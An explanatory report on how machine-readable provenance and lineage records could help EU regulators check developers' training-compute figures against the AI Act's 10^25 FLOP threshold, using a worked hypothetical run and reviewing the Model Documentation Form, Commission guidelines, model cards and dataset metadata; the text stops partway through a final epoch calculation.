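# Machine-readable provenance and lineage standards for AI training records

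## What a regulator must reconstruct, and what a record format can add

Training compute is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), such as individual additions and multiplications, used to train an AI model. The largest models take more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Regulators use training compute as a rough stand-in for a model's likely capability, partly because a developer can estimate it before anyone has tested the model. But they rely on the developer to supply the figure from its own records, which include logs of which chips ran and for how long, configuration files, and counts of training data. Provenance and lineage standards are published formats for such records, and many are designed to be readable by software.

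To check a claimed training compute figure, a regulator needs the quantities from which the figure is calculated and some reason to believe them. Compute reconstruction means working out a model's training compute from records after training, and its difficulty depends a good deal on the state of those records.

The question has legal consequences in the EU. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose AI model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", and so to pose systemic risk, once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP (European Commission, *Article 51*, text as of July 2026). That presumption brings extra duties, including evaluating the model, reporting serious incidents and keeping the model secure (European Commission, *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*, 2025). In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold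 a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, that the Commission had not committed to doing so, and that tens of models would probably cross it within months. The AI Office, the Commission body that supervises providers of general-purpose models, gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler).

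The AI Office has no compute measurement of its own. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that the EU, the UK and the US (where a new executive order revoked the main reporting order in January 2025) had all relied on compute figures reported by developers, with no independent technical means of checking them. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared threshold regimes and found none that attaches a duty to the compute a model uses once it is running, so the compute-based duties in those regimes depend entirely on the training figure.

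### Two ways to arrive at the figure

The hardware-based estimate multiplies four numbers:

C = N · L · H · U

N is the number of chips, L is the time they were in use in seconds, H is the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second, and U is the utilisation, the share of that peak speed that training achieves. If the number of chips changes during training, the European Commission has developers apply the formula to each period separately and add the results.

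Chip counts and hours appear in cluster logs and on invoices, and manufacturers publish peak speeds. Utilisation is harder to find. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an external study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, puts it between 20% and 60% for language models, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or for an earlier calculation to finish. An outsider without the figure has to guess. In its guidelines, the Commission assumed 50% for a language model whose published description gave 370,000 hours on H100 chips, and arrived at 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. Any value between 20% and 60% would have been defensible, giving results from 2.6 × 10²³ to 7.9 × 10²³ FLOP.

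A cloud provider could also do this calculation. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that providers multiply the four quantities for each customer, using allocation logs and billing records, and report the totals to the US Bureau of Industry and Security twice a year.

The architecture-based estimate ignores the chips and counts the work that the model itself requires:

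C ≈ 6 · P · D

P is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) and D is the number of training tokens (the fragments of text it learns from). The formula holds for dense transformers, the simplest form of the standard language model design, in which every token uses every parameter. The forward pass, which processes a token, takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2 · P operations. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter, takes about twice as many, or 4 · P, so training takes about 6 · P operations per token. A model that is only generating text does no backward pass, so it takes about 2 · P operations per token. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) uses the same approximation.

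The approximation leaves out some arithmetic that grows with the length of the texts. For Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, Erben and colleagues got 3.8 × 10²⁵ from the approximation and 4.06 × 10²⁵ from a detailed count. They also note that the hardware-based and architecture-based estimates can differ by up to a factor of two when an outsider has to guess some of the inputs.

Since the two formulas draw on different records, each ought to be a check on the other, and Erben and colleagues recommend that regulators ask for both. The check can be weaker than it looks, because of the way engineers commonly measure utilisation. They take the tokens processed per second, multiply by the operations each token needs, and divide by the combined peak speed of all the chips:

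U = 6 · P · (D / L) / (N · H)

Substituting this into the hardware formula cancels N, L and H, leaving 6 · P · D. A developer that reports a utilisation obtained this way has therefore given the architecture-based estimate twice. For an independent estimate, the utilisation must come from another source. Ansari points out that Nvidia's H100 already has on-chip counters that track operations, though they exist for debugging and a determined developer could interfere with them. Failing that, the regulator can compare the claimed chip-hours with a record the developer does not write, such as a cloud provider's bill.

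### The example run

The following training run is hypothetical. A developer trains a dense model of 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, in two phases. The developer also uses a model of the same size to generate 2.7 trillion tokens of synthetic text for its own private use, and the 15 trillion tokens include the synthetic text it keeps. Every chip has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second.

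| Stage | Chips | Days | Utilisation | Hardware-based estimate (FLOP) | Architecture-based estimate (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 8,192 | 25 | 40% | 7.08 × 10²⁴ | 9.00 × 10²⁴ for both phases |
| Phase 2 | 4,096 | 20 | 35% | 2.48 × 10²⁴ | (included above) |
| Synthetic data | 2,048 | 10 | 30% | 0.53 × 10²⁴ | 0.54 × 10²⁴ |
| Total | | | | 1.01 × 10²⁵ | 9.54 × 10²⁴ |

Phase 1's 25 days are 2.16 million seconds, so its hardware figure is 8,192 × 2,160,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.40, or 7.08 × 10²⁴. The other hardware figures are calculated the same way. Calculated from the architecture, the compute for training is 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³, or 9.00 × 10²⁴, and the compute for generating the synthetic text is 2 × 10¹¹ × 2.7 × 10¹², or 5.4 × 10²³.

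The totals differ by about 6%, which is close for estimates of this kind, but they fall on either side of 10²⁵. The law presumes that the model poses systemic risk under the hardware figure but not under the architecture figure. The EU guidelines accept estimates with an error of up to 30%, so a developer could submit either figure in good faith. Erben and colleagues suggest taking the harmonic mean of the two estimates, here 9.8 × 10²⁴, which is below the threshold, but Article 51 does not require this.

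Small differences in the inputs decide whether the hardware total reaches 10²⁵. The true total is just below that if utilisation in phase 1 was 39.5% and someone rounded it up to 40%, or if phase 1 lasted 24 days. The gap between the two totals might come from arithmetic that depends on text length, which 6 · P · D leaves out, since the discrepancy for Llama 3.1 was about this size. It might also come from steps that the developer ran twice after a crash. A regulator cannot tell which from the two totals alone, and would have to ask for the restart logs and the lengths of the training texts.

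Most models will not be so close to the threshold, and for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP none of this would matter. Good records help a regulator most in cases near the threshold, where a developer also has the most to gain from a favourable interpretation.

### The vocabulary of records

Seven terms recur in the standards. The examples come from the invented run. A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved during training.

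| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance | A record of what produced a thing, from which inputs, when and under whose responsibility | An entry for the final model file: the output of phase 2, from the phase 1 checkpoint, with dates and the name of the team |
| Lineage | The chain of provenance links from source data through successive steps to a finished model | Web text and synthetic text, then the phase 1 checkpoint, then the released model |
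| Schema | A published list of the fields a record may or must have, with their types and units | "Chip count: whole number, required. Duration: seconds, required." |
| Machine-readable record | A record that follows a schema, so that software can read and check it without a person interpreting the text | A file with chip count 8192 and duration 2160000, which a program can multiply out |
| Hash | A short fingerprint computed from a file, which changes if the file changes | Editing 40% to 39% in the phase 1 log gives the log a different hash |
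| Signature | A value computed from a file with a secret key, which anyone can check with the matching public key | The head of infrastructure signs the phase 1 log, and the AI Office can confirm whose key it was |
| Attestation | A digitally signed statement that a given step ran on given inputs and gave given outputs | A signed statement that phase 2 took checkpoint A and dataset B and produced model C, each identified by its hash |

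A record can have some of these properties without the others. A scanned letter from the chief executive may document provenance very well even though a program can't use it. A perfectly formatted file can also contain false information.

### Four kinds of dispute

If the AI Office doubts the developer's figure of 9.54 × 10²⁴, the dispute could be about four different things, and a record format that helps with one may not help with the others.

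They may disagree about what a field means, such as utilisation. The Commission's formula uses "GPU utilisation", and monitoring tools display a number with that name, but that number is normally the share of time in which the chip was doing any work at all. It can be 95% while training achieves 40% of peak speed. Entering 95% for phase 1 would give 1.68 × 10²⁵ for that phase alone. Peak speed is also ambiguous, because chips typically run twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, and a reader cannot tell from a bare figure which format the developer meant.

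Token counts can cause much larger errors. One of the models in the European Commission's annex has 2.6 billion parameters and was trained on 61 billion tokens, but its developer passed them through the model 164 times, for a total of about 10 trillion. A record with "training tokens: 61 billion" would correctly count the distinct tokens, but anyone who put that number into the formula would get a result too low by a factor of 164. A schema can easily prevent such disputes by defining the field as "tokens processed, counting repeats".

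The total also depends on which activities count. The Commission's guidelines include the generation of private synthetic data, whereas Erben and colleagues recommended leaving it out. Without it, the example run comes to 9.56 × 10²⁴ by the hardware estimate and 9.00 × 10²⁴ by the other, both under the threshold. A file format can't settle what the law should cover, but it can record each stage separately, so that a regulator can add or remove one without going back to the developer. Erben and colleagues observe that a hardware total doesn't allow anyone to work out afterwards which operations went where, so a regulator can't make that adjustment if the developer logged only total chip-hours for the year.

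A third argument concerns whether someone tampered with the record between the end of training and the day the regulator saw it. Hashes and signatures deal with this well, provided that the developer made them early and stored the hash where the developer could not later replace it. Providers send their notifications to the AI Office through a platform called EU SEND, which ensures the integrity and authenticity of what they share, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. This protects documents in transit, but it does not protect the logs from changes made in the months before.

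The hardest dispute is over whether the record was true and complete when the developer wrote it. A signature identifies who signed a log but doesn't show that its contents are true. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) argues that when a company fine-tunes a model for a client, sealing the training records prevents later edits but doesn't make the reported numbers truthful. The paper proposes rerunning randomly chosen parts of the training from saved checkpoints and comparing the results with the log. It demonstrates the method on fine-tuning a model of 7 billion parameters, a far smaller job than a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP.

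Comparing estimates does not solve this either. Erben and colleagues concede that the method cannot detect fraudulent reporting. Honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, so a mismatch proves little, and their example of an implausible gap is one of more than tenfold. A developer who underreported every figure by 20% would pass. To verify reports directly, the regulator or someone it trusts would need access to the hardware. A cloud provider's records come closest to that today, but they are weaker evidence when the provider and the developer belong to the same company.

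Completeness is slightly easier to check, because lineage can expose a gap. If the developer in the example leaves out phase 2, its hardware total falls to 7.6 × 10²⁴, and every remaining number is true. But the released model's hash then matches no output in the records, because phase 1 ended with a different file. Similarly, if no recorded run produced a private synthetic dataset, the regulator can ask where it came from. These checks catch careless omissions and half-hearted cheating. A developer willing to invent a consistent chain of records from end to end can still evade them, although that takes much more work than deleting a line and is riskier to ask of engineers.

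Formats for these records can therefore be judged by which of the four disputes each one narrows and how much work it saves the regulator. The invented run makes the second test easy to underrate, because it reduces to thirteen numbers that someone could check with a calculator. Erben and colleagues estimate that with 100,000 chips, some piece of hardware fails about every half hour. If each failure changed the number of chips in use, a 90-day run would break into more than 4,000 stretches, each of which would have to be calculated separately. They suggest that regulators accept averages instead of logs for individual chips, which is sensible as long as people have to read the logs. If the logs followed a common schema, a program could add up the stretches in seconds, and the regulator would not have to take the developer's averages on trust.

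## The EU's Model Documentation Form and compute guidelines

The EU already has a standard format for some of these records, the *Model Documentation Form*. This Word document accompanies the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary set of commitments that independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 July 2025. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025) presents the form as an easy way for developers to compile the information that Article 53 of the AI Act requires.

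The Act obliges developers to keep this documentation, but they don't have to use the form. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. Meta is not on the list, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so both must show some other way that they meet the documentation duty. In its compute guidelines, the Commission warns developers outside the Code to expect more requests for information, because the AI Office will know less about how they comply.

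The duty covers models trained with far less compute than the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. The guidelines generally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or generate images or video from text. Open-source models are exempt under certain conditions unless they pose systemic risk. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models released before 2 August 2025.

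Developers keep the form themselves. Companies that build products on a model receive some entries automatically, but the AI Office gets entries only when it requests them. The office must state the legal basis and purpose of each request, and may ask only for the items it strictly needs. It therefore has no standing collection of forms that a program could search for odd figures.

### What the form records about compute

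These are the fields related to training compute, with the entries for the example run. A hardware day is one chip in use for one day. The energy entry is based on an assumed draw of 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the cooling.

| Field | Precision for the AI Office | Precision for national authorities | Entry for the example run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | At least two significant figures | A range, such as 50 to 100 billion | 1.0 × 10¹¹ |
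| Training data, with the unit | At least two significant figures | At least one significant figure | 1.5 × 10¹³ tokens |
| Wall-clock time | At least one significant figure | A range, such as 1 to 3 months | 5 × 10¹ days (45 days of training) |
| Hardware days, by type of chip | At least one significant figure | None | 3 × 10⁵ |
| Training compute | At least two significant figures | Order of magnitude | 9.5 × 10²⁴ or 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, depending on the method |
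| Energy | At least two significant figures | The same | 1.0 × 10⁴ MWh |
| Methods for compute and energy | Free text | The same | A short description |

The form has no field for utilisation and no separate fields for each phase of training. Developers describe the main stages in about 400 words. They might include utilisation and details of each phase there, but the instructions do not require either.

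A regulator can do little with the number of hardware days without knowing the utilisation. At a full speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, 3 × 10⁵ hardware days would give 3 × 10⁵ × 86,400 × 10¹⁵, or 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At 20% utilisation the total is 5.2 × 10²⁴, and at 60% it is 1.6 × 10²⁵. The 10²⁵ threshold lies between these two totals, so the same entry could describe a model that the law presumes to pose systemic risk or one trained with about half the compute needed for that presumption.

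Rounding makes this worse, because an entry of 3 × 10⁵ could stand for anything from 250,000 to 350,000 hardware days. Even if the regulator knew that utilisation averaged 38% across the example run, the hardware-based estimate would range from 8.2 × 10²⁴ to 1.15 × 10²⁵. With utilisation unknown, it ranges from 4.3 × 10²⁴ to 1.8 × 10²⁵. The rounding range is proportionally widest when the leading digit is 2, since 2 × 10⁵ covers 150,000 to 250,000, a factor of 1.67. Developers may give more significant figures than the minimum, which would take almost no effort because their cluster logs normally contain exact totals.

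The rounding also hides a stage of the example run. The two training phases took 286,720 hardware days, and generating the synthetic text took another 20,480. Both 286,720 and the combined total of 307,200 round to 3 × 10⁵, so the regulator cannot tell from the rounded figure whether the developer counted the synthetic text generation. The developer must also describe the period it measured, which may make this clear.

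The missing number format also matters, because the same type of chip has different peak speeds in different formats. If the developer in the example had trained with 8-bit numbers, which double the peak speed, the upper end of the range would rise from 1.6 × 10²⁵ to 3.1 × 10²⁵.

A regulator could instead calculate the utilisation implied by the declared compute and judge whether it is believable. Dividing 9.5 × 10²⁴ by 2.6 × 10²⁵ gives 37%, which is unremarkable. If a developer declared only 5 × 10²⁴, about half the hardware-based figure, the implied utilisation would be 19%, or 23% if the hardware days were at the bottom of their rounding range. Neither of these lower figures would be strong evidence of anything wrong.

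The parameter and token counts give a much tighter check. Allowing for rounding in both entries, 6 · P · D for the example run lies between 8.7 × 10²⁴ and 9.8 × 10²⁴. A developer that declared only half its compute would also have to misstate the size of the model or of its training data, and anyone can count the parameters of a model whose files are public. The form works reasonably well for checking an architecture-based estimate of a simple model's compute, but poorly for checking a hardware-based one.

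It works less well for other models. Many large models are "mixtures of experts", in which each token uses only some of the parameters. Erben and colleagues say that the formula should use only these active parameters, but the form has a field only for the total. If each token in the example used 20 billion of the 100 billion parameters, the formula would give 9.0 × 10²⁴ using the form's total, when training had taken 1.8 × 10²⁴. Repeated data makes the result too low. The data field covers the size of the training set and doesn't say to count tokens again on each pass, so the Commission's own example of a model trained for 164 passes could be entered with only its 61 billion distinct tokens. The number of passes might still appear in the description of training, since the sample text for that description mentions it.

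The compute used to generate synthetic data is harder to recover from the form. The form has a checkbox for private synthetic data and a free-text field for the models and methods that produced it, but no field for the number of tokens generated. Suppose the developer in the example generated 2.7 trillion synthetic tokens and kept 0.3 trillion for training. A regulator who knew only about the tokens kept would estimate the compute for generating synthetic data at 6 × 10²², a ninth of the correct 5.4 × 10²³.

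A metered energy figure would help narrow down the hardware total, because developers report energy to two significant figures. With the assumed 1.4 kilowatts per chip, an entry of 1.0 × 10⁴ MWh would place the total between about 296,000 and 313,000 hardware days, a much narrower range than the hardware entry gives. But the form has no field for power per chip. It also allows a developer that doesn't know its energy use to estimate it from the computing resources, and such an estimate adds nothing because it is the hardware figure in different units.

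Even the compute entry may not show whether a model exceeds 10²⁵, the threshold above which Article 51 applies. The hardware-based total for the example run, 1.01 × 10²⁵, becomes 1.0 × 10²⁵ at two significant figures, an entry that covers totals from 9.95 × 10²⁴ to 1.05 × 10²⁵. National authorities would get even less detail. A developer could report the order of magnitude of 9.5 × 10²⁴ as 10²⁴ by truncating or 10²⁵ by rounding, and a model with exactly 100 billion parameters fits two of the size ranges.

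The form's provenance fields are a date, a version number, a list of any earlier models that the developer modified and, where available, a hash of the released model or the web address of the service. The hash identifies the model that the document describes but does not connect that model to a training run, because the form contains no hashes of logs, datasets or checkpoints.

The form already specifies field names, units and minimum precision, so turning it into a schema would take little work. Software could then collect the entries without manual retyping and reject any that lack a unit. But a schema with the same fields would leave all the ranges above as wide as they are. To narrow them, the schema would need exact hardware days, utilisation and number format for each phase, along with active parameters and tokens processed.

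### What the guidelines count

Even with complete entries, people could still disagree about which activities count toward the compute total. The form lets developers choose how to calculate it, so the only detailed official guidance on what to count is in an annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

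Developers should generally count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. For private synthetic data, this includes the compute used to generate samples that the developer throws away. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it counts the compute for all 100, since it needed them all to find the 10.

The annex also lets developers leave out compute used for evaluations, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), exploratory research, and failed experiments in generating synthetic data. The reasoning is that such research improves the model only through lessons that humans learn. That wording leaves it unclear how to treat experiments whose lessons an AI system applies without a person in between.

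Publicly accessible synthetic data is also exempt, because developers may be unable to distinguish it from other public text. This gives developers an incentive to publish their synthetic data. If the developer in the example published all its synthetic text, its hardware total would fall from 1.01 × 10²⁵ to 9.56 × 10²⁴, below the threshold, without any change to the model.

The exemption for recomputed activations can change the result by more than any of these. Activations are the intermediate results of the forward pass. To save memory, training software often discards them and recalculates them during the backward pass. If the developer in the example recomputed all of them, every token would need one extra forward pass, and the chips would perform about 8 · P · D operations instead of 6 · P · D, or 1.2 × 10²⁵ instead of 9.0 × 10²⁴. The guidelines allow the developer to leave out the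 extra operations, but counters on the chips would include them. A utilisation figure from such counters is therefore usable only if the record also states how much of the work was recomputation.

The guidelines define "training compute" in two ways. It means the cumulative total, including compute used to generate private synthetic data, when assessing whether a model poses systemic risk and for models that do. For other models, it means only the operations that directly contribute to updating the parameters. The form's compute field does not specify which definition to use. A developer that concluded its model was under the systemic-risk threshold could enter 9.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP for training alone, but a regulator checking that conclusion would need the larger total.

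Developers may choose any estimation method and judge for themselves whether the result is within the 30% margin, which is measured from the figure they report. The European Commission allows this margin because precise estimates can be difficult, especially before training has finished. If the true total for the example run were 1.01 × 10²⁵, a report of 7.8 × 10²⁴ would be within the margin. An estimate given to two significant figures therefore looks more accurate than the guidelines require it to be.

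In return, the Commission expects developers to document their method, assumptions and uncertainties. This may be the most useful part of the guidelines for a regulator, since the documentation could show the utilisation, the number format and the treatment of synthetic data. But the Commission has not prescribed a layout or a minimum list of assumptions, so two developers could both comply with documents that no program could compare.

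Erben and colleagues would count some compute differently. Their study for the Joint Research Centre builds on 2024 guidance from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. They describe the guidance as a consensus among several leading developers. They found it a useful baseline, but it needed additions to cover "cumulative" compute as the Act uses the term. Their main test for counting an operation is whether it updates the final model's parameters or produces a training signal that depends on that model's current state.

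| Activity | Commission guidelines | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Generating private synthetic data | Count, including discarded samples | Leave out if the data is reusable for other models |
| Generating public synthetic data | Need not count | Leave out |
| Failed experiments | Need not count | Leave out |
| Training an auxiliary model, such as one that scores answers | Need not count | Leave out, unless the two models improve each other during training |
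| Building a mixture of experts from existing models | Count the compute behind the combined weights | Count only the largest of the existing models |

The two rules in the last row can give results that differ by a factor of ten. If a developer combines ten models that each took 10²⁵ FLOP, the Commission's rule gives 10²⁶, while the other rule, which takes the maximum, gives 10²⁵. Erben and colleagues chose the maximum for practicality, but acknowledge that a developer could use it to hide compute by combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones.

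They also suggest exempting minor techniques from detailed tracking, with a cut-off of 20%. Their example is a late stage in training Tülu 405B, an open model, in which the model learned from pairs of better and worse answers. That stage took about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, compared with 4 × 10²⁵ for the original model, so tracking it would be a waste of effort. But the same cut-off would exempt the synthetic data in the example run, which is only 5% of the hardware total but determines which side of the threshold the run falls on. Separate entries for each stage would also keep a record usable if the Commission changed its list, as it says it may.

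### The records behind the figures

Erben and colleagues also list the evidence a regulator would need to verify a declared total, which is well beyond what the form requires. For the hardware-based estimate, they want utilisation logs for the entire training period, the measured share of peak speed, and chip specifications for the number format used. The basic inputs for the architecture-based estimate are active parameters and tokens for each phase. A fuller check also needs diagrams of how data moved between phases, a detailed description of the architecture, and the lengths of the training texts. Ideally, the developer would supply a formula for each phase and link every term to its supporting document.

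Those links would let a regulator who doubted the token count for phase 2 go straight to the file it came from, instead of searching through the developer's papers or sending another request.

The study's main recommendation is to base regulation on hardware measurements, because they are simple, capture the compute whatever training technique the developer uses, and reveal less about the model's design. By contrast, the form omits utilisation, and hardware days have the lowest minimum precision of its numerical fields. One limit of hardware measurements is that current tools cannot measure each program's utilisation separately when several share a chip. If those programs use different number formats, Erben and colleagues recommend using the peak speed for the smallest format, which may overstate the total.

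Erben and colleagues would accept the average number of chips in use, the average utilisation and the total running time instead of logs for individual chips. Some evidence suggests that this loses little accuracy. A chip failed about every three hours during the training of Llama 3, but they cite an estimate that these failures reduced utilisation by only about 1%.

Average utilisation needs careful definition. In the example run, utilisation was 40% for 25 days and 35% for 20 days, averaging 37.8% over time. Multiplying this average by the hardware days for the two phases gives 9.36 × 10²⁴, about 2% below the correct 9.56 × 10²⁴, because the phase with more chips also had the higher utilisation. With the synthetic data included, the error lowers the total from 1.01 × 10²⁵ to 9.9 × 10²⁴. Weighting the average by hardware days gives 38.6% and removes the error. A schema could specify the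 weighting in one line, but the form has a free-text method field, so each developer chooses how to average.

A regulator with both estimates can compare them, but the comparison is a coarse test. In the study, the two estimates correlated strongly across 23 models whose developers had disclosed enough information for both, and they typically differed by a factor of 1.4, with a spread of 0.68. Honest estimates can differ by a factor of two because they involve guessing. Better records could reduce that guessing, which would make a smaller gap suspicious, but they would not expose a developer that falsified both sets of inputs consistently.

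Erben and colleagues also look outside the developer's records. A regulator could make a third estimate from the energy used in training, if the data were detailed enough. Cloud providers could supply their own usage records, but about 75% of data centres are outside Europe, which makes it hard for the EU to compel them to do so. They therefore suggest that developers voluntarily ask their cloud provider for records to prove their own compliance. This would help an honest developer near the threshold, but a dishonest one could decline to take part or split the work among several providers.

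The study also recommends protected channels for whistleblowers, who may be the best source for finding out that a complete set of records is false. The EU now has such a channel. The AI Office has launched a tool that lets people working with developers report violations securely, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

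### Enforcement and the missing measurement rules

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents and information, evaluate models, order a developer to reduce risks or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fines also apply to false, incomplete or misleading answers to a request (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A developer that supplies a form with a false compute figure therefore risks a fine. However, proving the figure false would be difficult, because an honest one can be off by 30% and the hardware entry is given to only one significant figure.

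The first requests, sent on 24 August, seem to have focused on other matters. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, described them in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they protect their models from theft, what access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright, including some that had not published the required summary of their training data. Virkkunen did not mention training compute.

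Compute may still come up in this round. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers, thinks the requests show that the AI Office expects companies to have checked whether their models meet the criteria for general-purpose AI and systemic risk, and to have drafted their documentation. Both tasks depend on a compute estimate. Cornelißen cites press reports that the requests went mainly to companies not already in informal contact with the AI Office, so the largest developers may have discussed their figures in private. Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that in November the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

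The Commission could replace the free-text method with a common one. Article 53(5) of the Act, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Article 53.5*, empowers it to adopt delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation, that set out "measurement and calculation methodologies" for comparable and verifiable documentation. This power covers both compute and energy. The form allows for such a change by having developers describe their own methods only "in the absence of a delegated act".

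As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have adopted such an act. In February, *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that, according to an internal document, the methodology for energy consumption had moved down the Commission's list of priorities for the year. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) listed a review of the compute threshold among the priorities. The Commission may therefore change the threshold before it standardises how developers measure their compute against it.

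In July, the Commission adopted a regulation on how it carries out its new powers, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (European Commission, 2026). *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, a summary by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, describes rules on access to models, the choice of independent experts, confidentiality and the proceedings that can lead to a fine. These procedural rules could help the AI Office obtain evidence, but the method of counting FLOP is still in the non-binding guidelines.

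Work on energy has continued despite its lower priority. In April the Commission opened a consultation for a study on AI's energy use, which could also support an energy label for AI, according to MLex's *AI model providers asked to contribute to EU study on energy consumption* (2026). The consultation has since closed, and Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement* describes the study as preparation for a possible measurement framework under the Act. On 8 October, European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho closed an inquiry into the subject and urged the Commission to fulfil the Act's aims on energy data, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data* (2026).

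The form has not visibly changed. The European Commission still offered it as a Word file in September 2026, and no structured version appears to have followed. Energy rules could apply to developers before compute rules do. If the energy rules required metered readings for each training phase, they would also give the AI Office a way to check hardware days, which the present form does not provide.

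## Model cards, datasheets and dataset metadata

Model cards and datasheets are the best-known voluntary predecessors of the EU's Model Documentation Form. Researchers proposed both in 2018, mainly to help people avoid models and data that were biased or unsuited to their purpose, not to measure compute.

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, proposed a document of one or two pages to accompany each released model. They worried that a model could do well on average but badly for some groups, as face recognition systems did for darker-skinned women, so most of the nine sections cover intended uses and test results for each group. The template has prompts for the model's date, version and type, and for "information about training algorithms, parameters", which might lead a developer to state the model's size. It has no prompts for chips, training time or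 compute. According to the template, details of the training data "may not be possible to provide in practice". One of the paper's example cards, for a model that detects toxic comments, describes the training data as proprietary and does not state how much there is.

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) did the same for data, borrowing the name from the sheets that come with electronic components. Two of its many questions bear on compute: how many "instances" the dataset has, such as documents or photos, and what resources went into collecting the data, including computing and energy. In the example run, a datasheet for the synthetic text would be a natural place to record the 20,480 hardware days used to generate it.

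Gebru and colleagues wanted people to write datasheets by hand, because they hoped that answering the questions would make people think about what they were collecting. They ruled out using datasheets to track provenance or to prove what a dataset contains. In their trials, product teams tended to avoid legal and ethical questions that were grouped in one section, so the researchers spread them through the document. On lawyers' advice, they also replaced direct questions about compliance with factual ones. By that logic, regulators would do better to ask how many chips were used, and for how many days, than to ask whether the model exceeds the compute threshold.

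### The metadata block on Hugging Face

Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing AI models, made the model card partly machine-readable. Each card is a text file that starts with a block of labelled fields for software, followed by prose for people. According to Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, the fields include the licence, the training datasets and the "base model" from which the developer derived the new model. Many software libraries fill in some fields automatically when a developer uploads a model.

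The base model field is a simple lineage record. A program can follow it from a fine-tuned model to its parent, and if a developer merged several models, the field can list all of them. A regulator adding up the compute behind a merged model could use the field to find its parents, but would need their compute figures from elsewhere. The field gives only the parent's repository, so it doesn't show which file or version the developer used.

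The fields closest to compute are in an optional block on carbon emissions. Hugging Face's *Displaying carbon emissions for your model* specifies fields for the emissions in grams, the source of the figure, the type of training, the location and the hardware. The hardware field is free text, with "8 v100 GPUs" as the example. The block has no field for training time, so even when complete it gives N in the hardware formula but not L.

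A regulator could try to estimate the hardware days from the emissions by dividing them by the grid's carbon intensity to get the energy, then dividing that by the power per chip. If the example run used electricity that produced 0.4 kilograms of CO₂ per kilowatt-hour, its 10,322 MWh would have produced about 4.1 × 10⁹ grams. But a regulator who assumed 0.3 kilograms would get about 410,000 hardware days instead of the true 307,200. Hugging Face's method also counts only the power that the chips draw, and the data centre uses more for cooling. The regulator would still have to guess the utilisation.

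The prose part of the card could be more useful, because Hugging Face's template has an optional section called "Speeds, Sizes, Times" for details such as throughput and the start and end of training. If the developer in the example reported an average of 3.86 million tokens per second over 45 days, the total would be 15 trillion tokens. This counts every token each time the model processes it, as the architecture formula requires. But the developer would have to say that the average included stoppages, and a program would have to find the figure in a paragraph of text.

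### What Croissant records about a dataset

Croissant is a format for describing datasets in files that software can read. It extends schema.org, a vocabulary that websites use to label their content (*Croissant*, 2024). *Croissant Baker* (2026) lists four parts of a record: general information such as the name and licence, the files and their locations, the structure of the data, and details for machine learning such as which data is for training and which is for testing.

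Developers can adopt Croissant fairly easily for public data. When the format launched, Google Research announced that three large dataset collections, Kaggle, Hugging Face and OpenML, would support it. Adoption is harder for data that has to stay private. *Croissant Baker* presents a tool for producing records where governance rules forbid uploading the data, mostly in biomedicine. Developers of large language models would be in a similar position, since they rarely want to upload their training data.

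A Croissant record can settle which dataset a developer means. If it includes a hash of each file, a regulator can also check that the files are still the same. But, as with the data field in the Model Documentation Form, the size of a dataset is not the number of tokens processed. Suppose that the 15 trillion tokens in the example run are one dataset with one Croissant record. An epoch is one full pass through the data. The calculation for one epoch and for two is:

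6 · P · D = 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP

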